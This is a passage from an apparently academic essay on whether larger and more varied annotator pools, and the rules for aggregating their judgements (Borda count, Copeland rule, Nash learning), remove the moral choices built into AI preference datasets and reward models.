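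Designers who publish an unranked list of principles have not committed themselves to a ranking, and people with quite different moral views could accept every principle on it. However, the designers still need some way to handle conflicts between principles. In Anthropic's account of its method, which Buyl and colleagues quote, the model draws one principle for each comparison. If every principle is equally likely to be drawn, a value that appears in five principles has five times the influence of one that appears once. The designers may never have intended that weighting, but they would need to defend it once somebody pointed it out.

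Buyl and colleagues want preference datasets to record difficult choices and the reasons for them. Courts limit judges' discretion in a similar way, by requiring them to give reasons that a higher court can review. An annotator who preferred "See a doctor" to "Take an aspirin" would note which principle she had put first, and designers who trained on her choice could no longer say they didn't know how she had ranked the principles.

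## Does a large and varied annotator pool cancel these choices out?

OpenAI tuned its early assistant on the judgements of about 40 contractors, so any habit they shared could have passed into the model. An obvious remedy is to ask a much larger and more varied group. Designers would still choose whom to recruit and what to show them, but with enough varied annotators those choices might stop affecting the result, just as a pollster's choice of streets stops mattering once the poll covers the whole country.

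### Why more annotators should help

Personal quirks tend to average out. Suppose annotators rate, from −10 to 10, how much better the candid response about the friend's novel is than the tactful one. Individual ratings differ from the population's average for personal reasons, such as a memory of a cruel teacher or a misreading of the prompt. If these deviations are independent and have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of n ratings typically differs from the population's average by about 4/√n points. That is 0.4 points with 100 annotators and 0.04 with 10,000.

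Annotators are erratic. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A large pool averages out much of this inconsistency.

Averaging recovers what a population thinks. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 concerns whether a majority is right. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each of n voters (an odd number) independently has probability p of choosing it. The probability that the majority is correct is:

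P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n, so the formula adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half are right. If each voter is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), a majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Whenever p is above 1/2, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

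A result about Bayesian learners suggests that enough labels should also cancel out the designers' own starting assumptions. Suppose two designers disagree about how often annotators permit clinicians' questions about dangerous doses. One hypothesis is 80% of the time, and the other is 20%. The hopeful designer gives the 80% hypothesis a probability of 90%, and the sceptical designer gives it 10%. Each "permit" label multiplies the odds on that hypothesis by 4 (0.8 / 0.2), and each "refuse" label divides them by 4. After eight "permit" labels and two "refuse" labels, the odds have grown by a factor of 4^6 = 4,096. The hopeful designer's probability is now above 99.99% and the sceptic's is about 99.8%, so their starting assumptions make little difference.

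### Does moral disagreement meet the conditions?

Averaging annotators' judgments requires a random sample from the population of interest. This is possible even when people disagree about morality, because adults in Brazil have an average opinion whether or not moral questions have correct answers. But the designers must decide which population to sample.

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, and people disagree about whether "candour or tact?" has one. Anyone who relies on the theorem here must believe that it does, and that a typical annotator is more likely than not to find it. If each annotator has only a 40% chance of being right, then by the theorem's formula, enlarging the pool from 11 to 101 lowers the majority's chance of being right from 25% to about 2%. Designers can measure annotators' accuracy on painkiller doses by checking their responses against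 known correct answers, but they can't do this for moral questions.

The theorem also requires voters to err independently. Suppose 20% of questions contain a trap, such as a false claim in fluent prose. Annotators are right 30% of the time on those questions and 67.5% of the time on the rest, which still averages 60%. With a very large number of annotators, the majority will be right on nearly all the questions without a trap and wrong on nearly all the others, and adding more annotators won't fix this. A shared upbringing could have the same effect on moral questions. Polling more members of a society that condoned slavery would not have corrected the mistake.

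The two Bayesian designers converged because neither had ruled out either hypothesis, the labels were relevant to the question, and both read the labels the same way. A designer who gives a hypothesis zero probability will keep it at zero whatever the labels are. If the dataset contains no requests from clinicians, both hypotheses predict the labels equally well, and a million labels will leave the designers at their original 90% and 10%. They will also draw different conclusions if one of them thinks annotators who permit these requests are mostly being careless.

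Even when all these conditions hold, the designers come to agree only about what annotators would permit. They can't predict any labels from the claim that the assistant ought to exempt clinicians unless they also assume that annotators tend to judge correctly.

### Error that shrinks and error that stays

Suppose people in group A prefer a certain response 90% of the time and people in group B prefer it 20% of the time. How often annotators in a mixed pool prefer it depends on the proportion from each group. If the pool is 70% A and 30% B, they prefer it (0.7 × 90%) + (0.3 × 20%) = 69% of the time.

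| Group A / group B | Share preferring the response | Majority label | Standard error with 100 judgements | Standard error with 10,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 69% | Better | 4.6 points | 0.46 points |
| 50 / 50 | 55% | Better | 5.0 points | 0.50 points |
| 30 / 70 | 41% | Worse | 4.9 points | 0.49 points |

The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary between samples with the same mix of annotators. Collecting a hundred times as many judgements cuts it to a tenth, but the gaps between the different mixes' results of 69%, 55% and 41% stay the same. The label reverses when group A falls below about 43% of the pool. With 10,000 judgements, the designers will be almost certain of whichever label their mix produces.

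Suppose half of the assistant's users belong to each group but the pool is split 70/30. The figure the designers want is 55%, so their mix puts them 14 points off before any random error. Combining both kinds of error (as the square root of the average squared error) gives a typical miss of 14.7 points with 100 judgements and 14.0 points with 10,000. Paying for the extra 9,900 judgements would reduce the typical miss by less than one point.

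All three pools are varied in that both groups have a substantial share, so variety alone doesn't determine the label either. If the designers recorded each annotator's group, they could correct the mix afterwards by giving group B's judgements more weight, but they would still need to decide on the right proportions.

Choosing the mix of annotators usually requires a moral premise, though not necessarily one that favours either group's view. Designers who choose a 50/50 mix might argue that an assistant should reflect its users, a premise that members of both groups could accept. The resulting label agrees with group A, but the designers have not committed themselves to A's opinion. They would come much closer to doing so if they had tried several mixes and kept the one that produced the label they liked.

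### What PRISM's variety achieved

PRISM, one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues audited, was a serious attempt to improve the mix of annotators. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the online work platform Prolific. They matched the UK and US samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they set up 33 national studies, with quotas to keep countries with many Prolific workers from dominating, and balanced each study by gender where they could.

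Participants first described their background and values, then held up to six conversations. Two were about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community. They compared responses from up to four of 21 language models and rated each on a sliding scale to show how strongly they preferred one. This produced 8,011 conversations, each linked to an anonymous profile of the participant.

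This variety revealed differences that a narrower pool would have hidden. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by participants' ratings, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among people in the US, and a small Llama model dropped seven places in Asia. People's backgrounds only modestly predicted which topics they chose, but people who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different responses.

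To test how much it matters who decides, the researchers also drew small groups from the census-matched samples, let each group choose its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that served people poorly. All-male groups tended to choose models that suited other people less well.

One result complicates the case for a representative sample. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose models that suited the US population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by representative groups, but suited non-white people less well. The population average alone would not have shown that non-white people were worse served. Even the most popular model in the US sample was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three others chosen at random.

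Every participant spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not sway people. That was a reasonable precaution, but it gave participants who value thorough answers little chance to show that preference, whatever their background.

### When the responses hide the disagreement

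*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang et al.), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, tested whether people differ more than the responses they usually choose from. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and picked one of four responses.

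The researchers had selected three of the four responses by hand. Two stood at opposite ends of a dimension of values and one was balanced between them. The fourth was what a Llama model produced by default. Most prompts used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

- **Traditional or secular-rational:** whether a response emphasises religion and established beliefs, or reason and social change.
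- **Survival or self-expression:** whether it emphasises economic and physical security, or individual autonomy.

In all five countries, people's choices clustered around the balanced responses, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Zhang and co-authors then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, classify the answers. In English, nearly all answers leaned secular-rational and towards self-expression, whichever company had built the model. The models' range covered only 41% of the participants' scores.

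The 41% figure compares each person's average score with the lowest average scores among the models, so it doesn't mean that people would dislike 59% of the answers. People also chose from a set of answers that the researchers had deliberately varied, while the models gave their default answers. The comparison is still the relevant one for preference datasets, because designers usually ask people to choose among models' default answers.

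When the researchers sampled four responses per prompt from one model, only 15% of prompts produced at least one response expressing traditional values, and 30% produced at least one expressing survival values. If all four responses to a grieving user are secular, religious annotators can only choose among secular responses, however many annotators are added. Raising the models' "temperature", which makes their choice of words more random, did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

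As a remedy, Zhang and co-authors propose negatively correlated sampling, in which each response makes others of the same kind less likely. They implemented it by asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". The share of prompts with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither.

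They then tested whether a model could learn each of the four values from different candidate responses to PRISM's prompts. GPT-4o acted as the annotator and always chose the response closer to the value being tested. They tuned models on these choices and measured how often a tuned model's answers expressed that value more than the original model's did.

| Source of the candidate responses | How often the tuned model's answers won |
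|---|---|
| One model, sampled independently | Close to 50%, or chance |
| 21 models, sampled independently (PRISM's own responses) | Close to 50%, or chance |
| One model, asked for diverse values | About 70% to 90% |

The simulated annotators had the same values in every row, so their variety cannot explain the difference. Collecting responses from 21 models hardly helped either. GPT-4o both chose the training labels and judged the results, so its tendencies may have affected the exact percentages, but they would not easily explain such a large difference.

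The released dataset has 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English, from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas each prompt in PRISM and HH-RLHF has one annotator. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words. Three of the four responses to each conversation's opening prompt came from the new method, and the fourth was Llama's default.

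This is a real improvement, but it relies on a language model's interpretation of "diverse values". Traditional responses were still missing for 40% of the test prompts, and the test covered only two dimensions, which the researchers acknowledge leave out much of what people care about. A value the researchers overlooked could still be absent from the whole dataset if the model's responses don't express it.

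Designers also influence the result when the responses do differ. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two groups of equal size:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average value | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose responses 1 and 2 appear equally often among the candidates. Standard methods rank response 2 first if response 3 makes up 2% of the candidates, but response 1 first if response 3 makes up 4%. This reversal happens even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences, because a response's score depends on how often it beats the alternatives annotators saw. Response 1 does better than response 2 against response 3, so it gains when response 3 appears more often.

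Shirali and colleagues checked how common such reversals might be by simulating comparisons from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could alter the ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%. The rate for real preference datasets could be quite different.

### What a choice between two responses can't reveal

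Suppose half of a population loves candour and the other half loves tact just as strongly. Whichever two responses the designers show, each wins 50% of the time. A population that cares about neither would produce the same data. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use a case like this to prove that comparisons of two responses, with one comparison per person, cannot identify how preferences vary across a population, even with infinitely many people.

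A choice among three responses can separate the two populations. Suppose one response is very candid, one is very tactful and one is in between, with candour of 1, −1 and 0. Half of the people give candour a weight of 2 and half give it −2. If the chance of choosing a response is proportional to e raised to its score (the Bradley-Terry formula extended to three options), they choose as follows:

| Response | Divided population | Indifferent population |
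|---|---|---|
| Very candid | 44% | 33% |
| In between | 12% | 33% |
| Very tactful | 44% | 33% |

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that choices among three or more options are enough in general, provided that scores are weighted sums of known features, the responses vary enough in those features, and people's preferences are unrelated to which responses they see. Many varied comparisons from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features. The median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, which is very few for a reward model that can respond to thousands of properties of a text.

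Their experiment modestly supports the theory. They simulated people with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. For the opposites, models tuned on choices among three options were 58% accurate, compared with 52% and 55% for models tuned on choices between two. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three options (63% against 65%). Models given each person's type reached 71% to 77%, so most of the difficulty remained.

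An even split can also have causes other than a divided population. Everyone might waver, or nobody might have a preference and people might pick at random because the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two responses cannot distinguish these cases, and show what additional data would:

- **Asking the same person again** separates a divided population from a wavering one. If people are firmly divided, two different people disagree 50% of the time but one person asked twice never does. If everyone wavers, both figures are 50%.
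- **Letting people abstain** shows how many had no preference between the responses.

In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants gave their own most frequent answer about 87% of the time on cases that divided people. If opinion on such a case splits evenly, two different people disagree 50% of the time, while one person's answers on two days differ only about 23% of the time (2 × 0.87 × 0.13). Most of the disagreement is then between people and would remain even if researchers asked each person many times. This calculation treats one person's answers as independent, but people who remember their earlier answers may seem more settled in their views than they are.

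Asking ten annotators about each prompt shows how evenly people divide, but not how firmly they hold their views. Designers need to know both because, as Saravanan and colleagues point out, different causes of disagreement call for different responses. Designers can reasonably average the answers of people who waver, but when people firmly disagree, one answer for everyone will disappoint many of them, so designers might let the assistant adapt to its user. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that designers should ask whether annotators have a preference at all before deciding how to combine their answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, treats it as an open question when sparse and conflicting comparisons can identify people's differing preferences.

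Some designers may want only the population's average preference. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that a large pool can find it if preferences are symmetric, meaning that anyone who values a response more than average has a counterpart who values it less by the same amount. The response that most people choose is then also the one with the higher average value. The paper's training method relies on this fact. In a test on simulated people modelled on real ones, which did not assume symmetry, the method reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%.

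Without symmetry, a large pool can confirm the wrong answer. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of people slightly prefer a response, valuing it at 1 point more than the alternative, and 30% value it at 3 points less. The average is (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 3) = −0.2, so the response is worse on average, but by the Bradley-Terry formula it wins about 53% of comparisons. If the minority values it at 10 points less, the average falls to −2.3 and the response still wins 51%. Their own method would not help here, because it also follows the majority. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average value unless it has some information about which annotator gave which answer. (Whether strong feelings ought to count for more is a separate, moral question.)

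### What size and variety can fix

| Problem | More annotators | More varied annotators | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, moods and unlucky samples | Fix it, if errors are independent | Little effect | Asking people again |
| A group is missing from the pool | No effect | Fix it, if the new recruits include that group | Recruiting in more languages |
| Groups have the wrong proportions | No effect | Help only with the right proportions | Recording groups and reweighting |
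| Annotators share a mistaken belief | No effect | Help if the new recruits don't share it | Checking facts independently |
| Candidate responses are too alike | No effect | No effect | Negatively correlated sampling |
| Split opinion looks like wavering or indifference | No effect | No effect | Repeated questions, three options or a way to abstain |
| Designers must decide whose views should count | No effect | No effect | A moral argument |

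Designers can make progress on the first six problems by spending more or asking better questions. For the last one, they could sample users, citizens or everyone the assistant's answers affect. However large and varied these samples are, they can still produce opposite labels if the three populations contain different shares of groups A and B, and the designers will have to defend the label they use.

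## Does combining conflicting judgements take a moral side?

After choosing annotators, designers must decide how to handle disagreement among them. A reward model gives each response a single score, so training it on conflicting choices turns them into one ranking. Any procedure that does this is an aggregation rule, even if the designers never thought of it as one. Researchers compare such rules in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, and several have recently applied it to reward models.

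### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that standard preference learning ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a learner that can give each response any score.

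The result follows from how training fits the Bradley-Terry formula. Once the scores stop changing, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

In the earlier example, a user wanted an opinion on a friend's bad novel. Suppose response A is candid, B is tactful, and C is a clumsier version of B. Suppose also that 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

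| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (candid) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B (tactful) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C (clumsily tactful) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B has the highest average win rate and therefore the highest score. Three scores cannot reproduce all three win rates here, so the fitted model predicts that 42% of people would choose A over B, when 60% do. If the designers remove C, which nobody ranked first, only the comparison between A and B remains, so A comes first even though nobody has changed their mind about candour or tact.

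Social choice theorists call B and C clones because everyone in this example ranks them next to each other. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, warn that clones can badly distort a Borda count and that chatbots may often produce nearly identical responses. Here, tact wins because a language model happened to write a second, worse tactful response.

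How often C appears also matters, as in the earlier example from Shirali and colleagues. If A and B are equally common, B comes first only when C makes up more than a fifth of the candidates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. But the designers then have to choose how to measure similarity. A religious and a secular letter of condolence might share most of their words, but some readers would be offended to hear them called near-duplicates.

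Developers often take a majority vote among several annotators before training, to remove what they regard as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. In the example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. The vote would therefore switch the assistant from tact to candour, even if the designers thought they were only cleaning their labels.

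Real reward models follow these rules only approximately. A network's scores all depend on the same parameters, so training can't adjust each score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that even a simple model with shared parameters can score one response below another when every annotator prefers the first.

### A case for each winner

The case for A is the usual case for majority rule. Each annotator counts equally, and more of them prefer A to B. A defender of A can add that a response nobody ranks first should not affect the choice between the other two.

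The case for B is that it has broader support, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours compromises that most people can accept over responses with a narrower majority behind them. The classic criticism is that this rewards blandness, because a distinctive response that some people love and others hate will lose many comparisons. Blandness might be acceptable in advice to a grieving stranger, but it would ruin satire.

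The strength of the case for B depends on what C is, even though the win rates are the same either way. If C is a clumsy copy of B, the 40% rank A last simply because there are now two tactful responses to put above it, which gives no new evidence of how much they dislike candour. If C is a refusal to comment on the novel, they would rather have no answer than a candid one. They probably object to candour quite strongly, and that seems a good reason to prefer the compromise.

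A utilitarian wants the response with the highest average value but can't tell from the rankings which one that is. Both populations below would produce the win rates in the example.

| | Value of A and B to the 60% | Value of A and B to the 40% | Average value of A | Average value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority cares little | 10 and 9 | 0 and 10 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| Majority cares a lot | 10 and 1 | 8 and 10 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

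Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would come first. Changing the rule would not remove the problem entirely, because every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonest votes. Paid annotators rarely know enough about one another's choices to try this, but an organised group voting on a public website might.

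### What social choice theory can settle

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose their aggregation rule deliberately, using social choice theory. They expect this to produce fairer systems, better answers to factual questions and wider public acceptance. In one of their proposals, developers have a jury rank the responses to each prompt and combine the rankings by an explicit rule before training the reward model.

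The theory's most famous result, proved by Kenneth Arrow in 1951, limits any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking. Arrow asked for two other properties: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should too, and the order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. He proved that, with three or more options, the only rule with both properties is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. The Borda count lacks the second property, which is why removing C can reverse the order of A and B. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three well-known rules pick three different winners.

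In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue, in reply to Conitzer and colleagues, that combining people's judgements moves the moral choices elsewhere rather than avoiding them. Someone still has to decide who takes part, how to measure their views and which rule to apply.

Baum and Slavkovik also show that a single person needs a way to combine moral considerations. Suppose a moderator has to decide whether to remove a post containing the wartime photograph "Napalm Girl". It shows a naked child, but it is a historical document and in the public domain. If the moderator counts the considerations in favour of each option, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. But if any serious objection rules an option out, neither option is acceptable. The moderator could ask the public instead, but each person would face the same problem, and someone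 would then have to combine their answers.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Conitzer and colleagues leave open who should give feedback, and even whether every evaluator's vote should count equally, since some have more experience. They claim that social choice theory is well placed to help answer such questions, not that aggregation is morally neutral. Baum and Slavkovik reply, in effect, that the answers need moral arguments that no theory of aggregation supplies.

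Baum and Slavkovik seem right about this. Arrow's theorem shows that designers must give up something, but they need a moral or practical reason to decide what. Conitzer and colleagues still have a good case for making the choice openly, because otherwise designers end up with the Borda count by default. Moving the moral choice from the disputed question to how to settle it can also make the choice easier, since people who will never agree about candour may agree to put the matter to a vote.

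### How much a combined ranking can lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns that users dislike this information, so the assistant mentions it less often. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

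Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure losses of this kind in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define distortion as the ratio of the best average value an assistant could achieve to the average value it does achieve, in the worst case over all possible populations. A ratio of 1 means nothing is lost. If the best possible average is 0.8 and the assistant achieves 0.4, the ratio is 2.

In their model, each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses by a Bradley-Terry formula of their own. A number β describes how reliably choices follow values. When β is 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one more than 99% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least:

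(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This comes to about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. In the second case, there are populations for which no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average, however many people take part. More reliable choices make the problem worse because inconsistency carries information about how much people care. Someone with a slight preference will often choose the other response. If everyone always chose the response they preferred, slight and strong preferences would look the same.

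Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the minimum. Training normally also has to keep the assistant close to the original language model, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method, achieves the minimum. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. In the example of the novel, it would always choose A, because a majority prefers A to both rivals.

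These are worst cases, and they don't show how much real assistants lose. A method with a better guarantee can still do worse for some populations. Where the majority cares little, for example, A has an average value of only 6.0, so Nash learning would do worse than the Borda count.

The definition of distortion also involves a moral position, because it measures an assistant by average value. Gölz and colleagues describe a high average as a minimal requirement, but not everyone would accept it as the standard. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are the same, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Others would deny that small benefits to many users could justify a serious wrong to one. Designers who defend a switch to Nash learning only by its lower distortion are relying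 on a broadly utilitarian standard.

### Keeping the disagreement

Designers can also keep the judgements separate at first. Xu and colleagues, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, urge developers to publish every annotator's labels. They cite evidence that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, and that error alone explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. Separate labels let other researchers try a different rule for combining them or look for groups that the combined ranking ignores. But an assistant still has to give an answer, so keeping the labels separate only postpones the decision about how to use them.

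Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each response. They tested it on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgement scored a harmful response above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick an assistant. A model that estimated ranges, and scored each response by the low end of its range, did so for 13%. It was almost as accurate as the ordinary model at identifying helpful responses (66% against 68%). But using the low end is also an aggregation rule, under which a bad judgement on either criterion is almost enough to rule out a response.

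Another approach is to model groups of annotators. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped people by how often they gave the same labels, using 40 sentiment, emotion and hate speech datasets in 18 languages. Models of these groups classified texts better than models trained on majority votes or on each annotator separately. But the researchers scored every model against majority-vote labels, so representing a minority correctly did not improve a model's score when the majority disagreed. In some of the hate speech datasets, the label "hate" took priority when four annotators split evenly. This rule makes sense if missing hate speech is worse than wrongly flagging a harmless post, which is a moral judgement.

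An assistant could also answer different groups differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. It simulated one comparison per person and looked at six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table shows distortion for whichever group fared worst.

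| How the method chose coffees | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| One mix for everyone, by Nash learning | 1.28 |
| All four coffees equally often | 1.12 |
| Mixes adapted to people's groups | 1.08 |

A figure of 1.28 means that the group's own best mix would have been worth 28% more to its members. Nash learning raised satisfaction across the whole population but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-served group would have been better off with a coffee chosen at random. Adapting to groups largely solved this, but only for groups the researchers had named beforehand, and they chose those groups partly by judgement. If the designers of the college assistant never thought to name low-income students as a group, they would have no guarantee about how well it served those students.

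Designers could try to model every individual instead. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of people's ratings of English texts, for example for politeness or hatefulness. The algorithms were less accurate at predicting the ratings of people who disagreed more with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the mean squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared rating range. On a scale with a range of 100 points, a typical error of 20 points would grow to about 25. The amount of data a person had supplied made no significant difference to accuracy.

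This evidence is correlational, and careless annotators may explain part of the pattern, since they disagree with others and are hard to predict. The datasets also contain ratings of texts, not choices between an assistant's responses. But if the pattern holds for assistants, personalisation will work least well for people with unusual views, whom a majority vote already overrules.

### What personalised assistants leave open

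If an assistant could predict each user perfectly, it could be candid with people who want candour and tactful with everyone else. Baum and Slavkovik give a moral reason to want this. They draw on a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism, under which some decisions belong to individuals, whatever the group prefers. For example, someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want their phone to block nude images. If the phone followed the average user's view, its owner would lose that decision.

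Designers still have to decide which matters are personal. If a manager asks how to dismiss an employee, an assistant that perfectly predicts the manager's wishes still gives the employee's wishes no weight. Conitzer and colleagues would ideally consider everyone an AI system affects, including small children and animals, who would need others to represent them.

Designers also have to decide which preferences to override. Most would let users turn off an assistant's tact but would not let it help them poison a neighbour. Requests for constant flattery or for insulting jokes about a minority fall between these extremes. Refusing some of these requests requires a view about harm or respect, and granting them all requires a view about why users' wishes should prevail.

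Some systems cannot adapt to each person. A hospital that uses software to decide which patients to treat first, for example, needs one policy for all of them. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate assistants for separate groups could divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals might conflict.

### What a rule commits its designers to

Every approach described here needs some premise about how to treat people who disagree, which supports the weak claim. This includes personalisation, because its designers must say whose preferences count and when they may refuse to follow those preferences.

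Cases like the novel give the strong claim some support. If designers defend the tactful response by saying that the combined ranking is a fair way to settle the disagreement, they have to reject the principle that a response should win if a majority prefers it to every rival. Many people hold that principle and could not accept this defence. So the designers have taken a specific and contested position on fairness between people with different views, but they have not ranked tact above candour, because the same rule would have favoured candour if the annotators' rankings had been different.

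Designers who use the Borda count also haven't adopted a whole moral theory. A utilitarian could approve of it when the majority cares little about the outcome but reject it when the majority cares a lot. An egalitarian might accept it because it favours compromises, then object when it selects responses that withhold information from poor students. Where two rules select the same response, designers can use either without taking a side between them.

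Many designers probably use the Borda count only because it comes with the standard method. If they defend it only on grounds of cost, they take no position on whether it treated the 60% who preferred candour fairly.
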